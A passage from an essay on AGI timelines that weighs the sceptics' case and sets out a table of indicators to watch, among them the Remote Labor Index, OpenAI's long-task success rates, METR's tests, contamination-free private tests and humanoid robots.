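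"Directionally correct" is weak praise on its own, because Dreyfus's tree-climber was also getting closer to the moon. Unlike the climber, AI has improved at many kinds of work at once, from mathematics to animation. To show that current methods can't reach AGI, a sceptic would need to find a necessary ability that doesn't improve while companies spend more and everything else gets better. METR's staff have seen models improve within a year even at judgement, which looked like a good candidate.

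### What to watch

Some results over the next few years would be much more informative than others.

| What to watch | AGI looks nearer if | AGI looks further off if |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | The best score passes 90% by late 2027 | It levels off near 50 or 60% |
| Unaided success on 4–8 hour tasks at OpenAI | It rises from 35% to over 80% | It stays below 50% while benchmark horizons keep doubling |
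| Tests of AI that models design for METR | METR's staff choose to use them | The staff still find none useful in 2028 |
| Private tests written after a model's training | Models do as well as on older tests of equal difficulty | Their scores drop sharply |
| Humanoid robots | They work dependably in buildings they have never seen | They work only on prepared production lines |

The 90% in the first row comes from extending the past year's trend. The odds of success on the Remote Labor Index grew about 27-fold between October 2025 and November 2026, and at that pace the score would reach 90% around August 2027. A score of 70% by then would still be fast progress, but it would suggest that the remaining projects are harder in some way that current training doesn't address.

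A perfect score on another public test would be little evidence that general intelligence is closer, because questions from such tests have leaked into training data. Nor would slow adoption show that it is far off, since a hospital may wait years to use a system that already works.

The second row depends on OpenAI continuing to publish its figures. The company has again proposed that all AI labs publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their research, but it has not said when it will next update its own.
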